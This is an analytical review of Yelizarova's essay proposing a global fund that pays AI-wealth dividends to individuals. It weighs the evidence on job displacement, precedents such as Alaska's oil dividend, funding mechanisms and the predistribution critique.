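In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues that AI could make a few companies and countries very rich while most people earn less from work, and that a global fund should share the gains. She wrote the essay for an anthology on how economic institutions should change if AGI arrives. Cheng (2025) introduced the anthology on 10 April 2025 in *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* and named her as a contributor. The essay is undated, but it came out after that introduction and was online by April 2026.

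She presents this as one possible future and writes that it "shouldn't be treated as a forecast". She expects that widespread access to AGI would bring different economic problems.

### The steps of the argument

1. AI does a growing share of paid work, including complex projects that last several weeks, and does it more cheaply than people. Millions lose their jobs.
2. Income moves from workers to owners. AI labs, cloud providers, chipmakers and large companies that automate their work take most of the gains. Goods may become cheaper, but if incomes fall faster than prices, people can still afford less.
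3. Governments collect less tax from wages just as more people need support.
4. Poorer countries lose most. They have little tax revenue and little influence over AI, and companies may move factories back home once machines cost less than the cheapest workers.
5. National remedies such as retraining, tax reform and regional basic income pilots fall short, because the problem crosses borders.
6. A global fund should therefore collect part of the wealth from AI and pay regular dividends to individuals in every country, starting with the poorest communities.

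Cheng reports that income and payroll taxes make up 84% of US federal revenue and corporate taxes only 9%. The first figure somewhat overstates how much revenue depends on wages, since Americans also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of that, about 11%, going to the Global South excluding China. Cheng (2025) also argues in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* that automation threatens the "development ladder" that has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

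The claim that national remedies fall short is much stronger for poor countries than for rich ones. The US government could tax American AI companies and pay Americans, but Kenya has no comparable companies to tax. This is a good reason to move money between countries, but not by itself a reason to pay individuals directly. In Addis Fortune (2025), Noreena Hertz proposed an International AI Dividend Fund that would direct its payouts to the countries hardest hit by automation. Yelizarova mentions public services funded through international tax treaties as another option, but does not explain why a dividend would be better.

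### Evidence that AI is replacing workers

The rest of the argument depends on AI replacing labour on a very large scale, which had not happened by late 2026. Cheng cites studies from Oxford and the IMF that put the share of jobs AI could directly replace at between 30% and 47%. These are estimates of what AI could do, and employers may be slow to replace workers or may reorganise the jobs instead.

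The reading list for the CSIS podcast with Adrian Brown includes two works from 2025 that reach different conclusions. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is some of the best evidence that AI has already reduced hiring, but it covers one age group in certain occupations, and the effect was mostly on jobs rather than pay.

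In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They expected many people to move into work that involves supervising AI. Francesco Fuso Nerini, whose proposals for sharing AI wealth appear in an article by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, thinks AI has so far supported workers more than it has replaced them. In July 2026, the Windfall Trust's own workshop was still planning for both a slow and a fast scenario for 2030.

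Yelizarova replies that her proposal is for one scenario and that institutions take time to design. That justifies drafting a plan even if mass displacement is unlikely. It is a weaker case for collecting large sums now, and she does not estimate how likely her scenario is.

### Why everyone would have a claim

Yelizarova says everyone has a legitimate claim to part of the wealth from AI, because developers build the technology from public data, shared infrastructure and knowledge that humanity has accumulated over centuries. She therefore does not consider the dividend charity. She suggests that society give AI companies the broad copyright exemptions they want in exchange for a living income.

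This argument from shared knowledge would also seem to give everyone a claim on the profits of drug companies and carmakers, which rely on centuries of shared knowledge too. It also does not match her order of payment, since a farmer who has never been online would be paid before a journalist in London, who probably contributed more to the training data. Her other reason, that everyone is exposed to the upheaval AI may cause, fits the plan better because it supports paying people according to how badly they are affected, whatever they contributed.

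She gives two examples of communities that already share wealth in this way:

| | Alaska | Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Oil | Casinos |
| Typical payment | $1,000 to $2,000 a year | $3,000 to $6,000, twice a year |
| Legal protection | State law; the state can cut or pause payments | Tribal law, with a legal entitlement |
| Children | Included as residents | Shares held in trust until adulthood, often with required financial training |

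Yelizarova prefers the Cherokee model to Alaska's because its members have firmer rights. But in both cases a government controls the source of the money and knows who its members are. Alaska has fewer than a million residents, and the tribe has fewer than 20,000 members. A global fund would start with no oil field or casino and no government to enforce its claims. She recognises that writing a personal right to a share into law would take "creative legal thinking", but does not propose a way to do it.

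She cites Russia as a warning. After the Soviet Union fell, the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state-owned companies. Many people needed cash and did not understand the vouchers, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a small group of oligarchs ended up with much of the wealth. She says Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme because it educated the public and had a more stable economy.

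She places the Czechoslovak scheme a year after Russia's, but Czechoslovakia held its first round of bidding in spring 1992, before Russia began distributing vouchers that October. The Czech scheme was also less successful than she suggests. Investment funds gathered most of the vouchers, and some managers stripped companies of their assets, a practice Czechs call "tunnelling". The comparison still supports her main point that people need to understand and trust such a scheme before the money arrives. It also favours paying dividends from a common fund over handing out shares that poor people may have to sell.

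### How much a dividend might pay

Critics often say there is not enough money for a worldwide dividend. Yelizarova answers that automation could create enormous new wealth and make goods cheaper, so even modest payments might buy a lot.

The following example does not come from her essay. World GDP is about $120 trillion a year. Suppose one company earns 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion, and gives away 20% of whatever it earns above 1% of world GDP. It would pay 20% of $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion a year.

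- Divided among all 8.3 billion people, this comes to about $29 each per year.
- Divided among only the poorest 800 million, it comes to $300 each per year, or 82 cents a day.

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, so 82 cents a day would matter a great deal to someone below it but make almost no difference to a laid-off office worker in Poland. Paying everyone $300 would take about $2.5 trillion a year, which would require roughly ten such companies, together earning a fifth of world GDP. Paying everyone $1,000, the low end of Alaska's dividend, would take $8.3 trillion, about 7% of world GDP.

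This means the plan could reduce extreme poverty long before it could replace anyone's wages. Lower prices would help, but rent and land may not become cheaper just because AI does more of the work.

### Four ways to fund it

Yelizarova starts with profit pledges such as the Windfall Clause. She thinks the Clause's original form is probably inadequate, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below the threshold. She wants tighter definitions and stronger enforcement. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, a study of oil, gas and mining multinationals, supports her concern. It found that they moved part of their windfall profits to low-tax countries when commodity prices rose.

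Companies might still have a reason to sign a windfall clause. In the mathematical model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), firms gain most from joining when competition to build AI is most dangerous, because the agreement spreads the risk. However, that reason may no longer apply to the winner when the payment is due.

Equity stakes avoid some of this trouble because a fund that owns shares has a legal claim on a company's future value, which is harder to evade than a promise about profits. Yelizarova cites a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for large companies to contribute equity to a fund that pays all US citizens. But the fund has to acquire its stakes early, before anyone knows whether labs, chipmakers, cloud providers or ordinary companies using AI will make the most money. At a July 2025 workshop, she spoke about where wealth might concentrate,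 according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

Anthropic has since proposed a version of this. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it will commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approve, and the board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", among other things. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that, unlike a nonprofit foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year or file public tax returns. Recipients would have no right to the money, whereas Yelizarova wants individuals to hold formal, lasting claims.

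Charging companies that automate would make users of AI, as well as its developers, contribute to the global fund. AI providers would require a large company that replaced much of its workforce to pay into the fund or lose access to advanced AI. Yelizarova admits that this would work only if labs cooperated with one another and customers complied. Any lab that dropped the requirement could win customers from the others. The charge would also not apply to new companies that used AI from the start and never had workers to replace.

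Taxes are the only route that does not depend on companies volunteering. Governments would tax capital income or productivity gains from AI and send part of the revenue to the fund. Yelizarova accepts that governments find it hard to tax powerful domestic industries and to coordinate with one another. She expects this to change if job losses weaken demand so much that governments have to support consumption. But a US government trying to revive the American economy would have more reason to pay Americans than Nigerians.

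The same problem seems to exist in American politics in 2026. IBTimes UK's *The Billionaire Tax Backfire?* (2026) reported that Donald Trump had suggested giving Americans a share of AI wealth. Diamant's *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reported that nearly seven in ten Americans supported requiring transfers from AI companies. These ideas are about sharing American wealth with Americans. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggested that AI companies may see a state fund as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A global fund could not offer them that protection.

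Voters may be more willing to send money abroad than their governments are. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) surveyed 8,000 people in the US, France, Germany, Spain and the UK about a worldwide charge on carbon emissions, with the revenue paid equally to every person. Three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it, though they understood it would cost them money. The payment is very similar to Yelizarova's dividend. But getting several governments to adopt such a policy and keep paying after elections is harder than winning support for it in a survey.

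### Sharing power before the profits arrive

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning wrote the Collective Intelligence Project's critique of the Windfall Clause, published on 5 August 2024, before Yelizarova's essay. They call their alternative "predistribution", which means spreading skills, technology and ownership before AI makes a few people extremely rich.

The Collective Intelligence Project essay draws a comparison with the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which the US government broke up. Bell's revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world GDP. The essay argues that if a company's profits reached 1% of world GDP, governments would probably split it up or nationalise it before it paid anything under the Clause. A company too powerful for that could also ignore its contract.

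In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning extend the objection to universal basic income. They argue that if governments introduce payments only after jobs disappear, recipients will have little power to stop cuts. They propose access to computing power, cheaper AI for poorer regions, training in how to use it, and national funds that own shares in AI companies.

Yelizarova does not mention Huang and Manning by name. She says others are working to prevent extreme concentration of power, for example through antitrust law or public AI infrastructure, and that her proposal is for a future in which it happens anyway. Her practical plans also overlap with theirs. Huang and Manning accept that an early basic income could count as predistribution, and Yelizarova wants to start small payments before the fund can cover everyone. She also co-wrote *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*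 (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which is about giving people in poorer countries access to AI's benefits. Liu argues in *Defining Predistribution* that the concept is poorly defined, which makes the disagreement look sharper than it is.

Yelizarova expects an AI crisis to give anyone with a plan ready a chance to introduce reforms, as earlier crises did. She points out that industrialisation led to pensions, labour laws and public schools once its harms became too great to ignore. She also cites the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where 44 countries designed the IMF and World Bank after the Great Depression and during the Second World War.

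Huang and Manning expect the opposite, and their argument is stronger in the scenario Yelizarova describes. Factory owners needed workers, so a strike could force them to compromise. If AI does most of the work, a strike does the owners little harm. Governments that depend less on taxing wages may also have less reason to listen to citizens. Yelizarova suggests that the powerful may come to see redistribution as in their long-term interest, but she does not explain what would replace workers' lost bargaining power. This is a good reason to secure equity or tax rules before workers lose that power.

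In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million to work on AI's economic effects, including ideas related to Yelizarova's. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that the foundation would fund better measurement of those effects, help for workers, and new ways to share the gains around the world. They want to study ideas including windfall mechanisms, taxes on capital, and public wealth funds modelled on those of Norway and Alaska. They did not mention Yelizarova's essay or promise to fund a global dividend.
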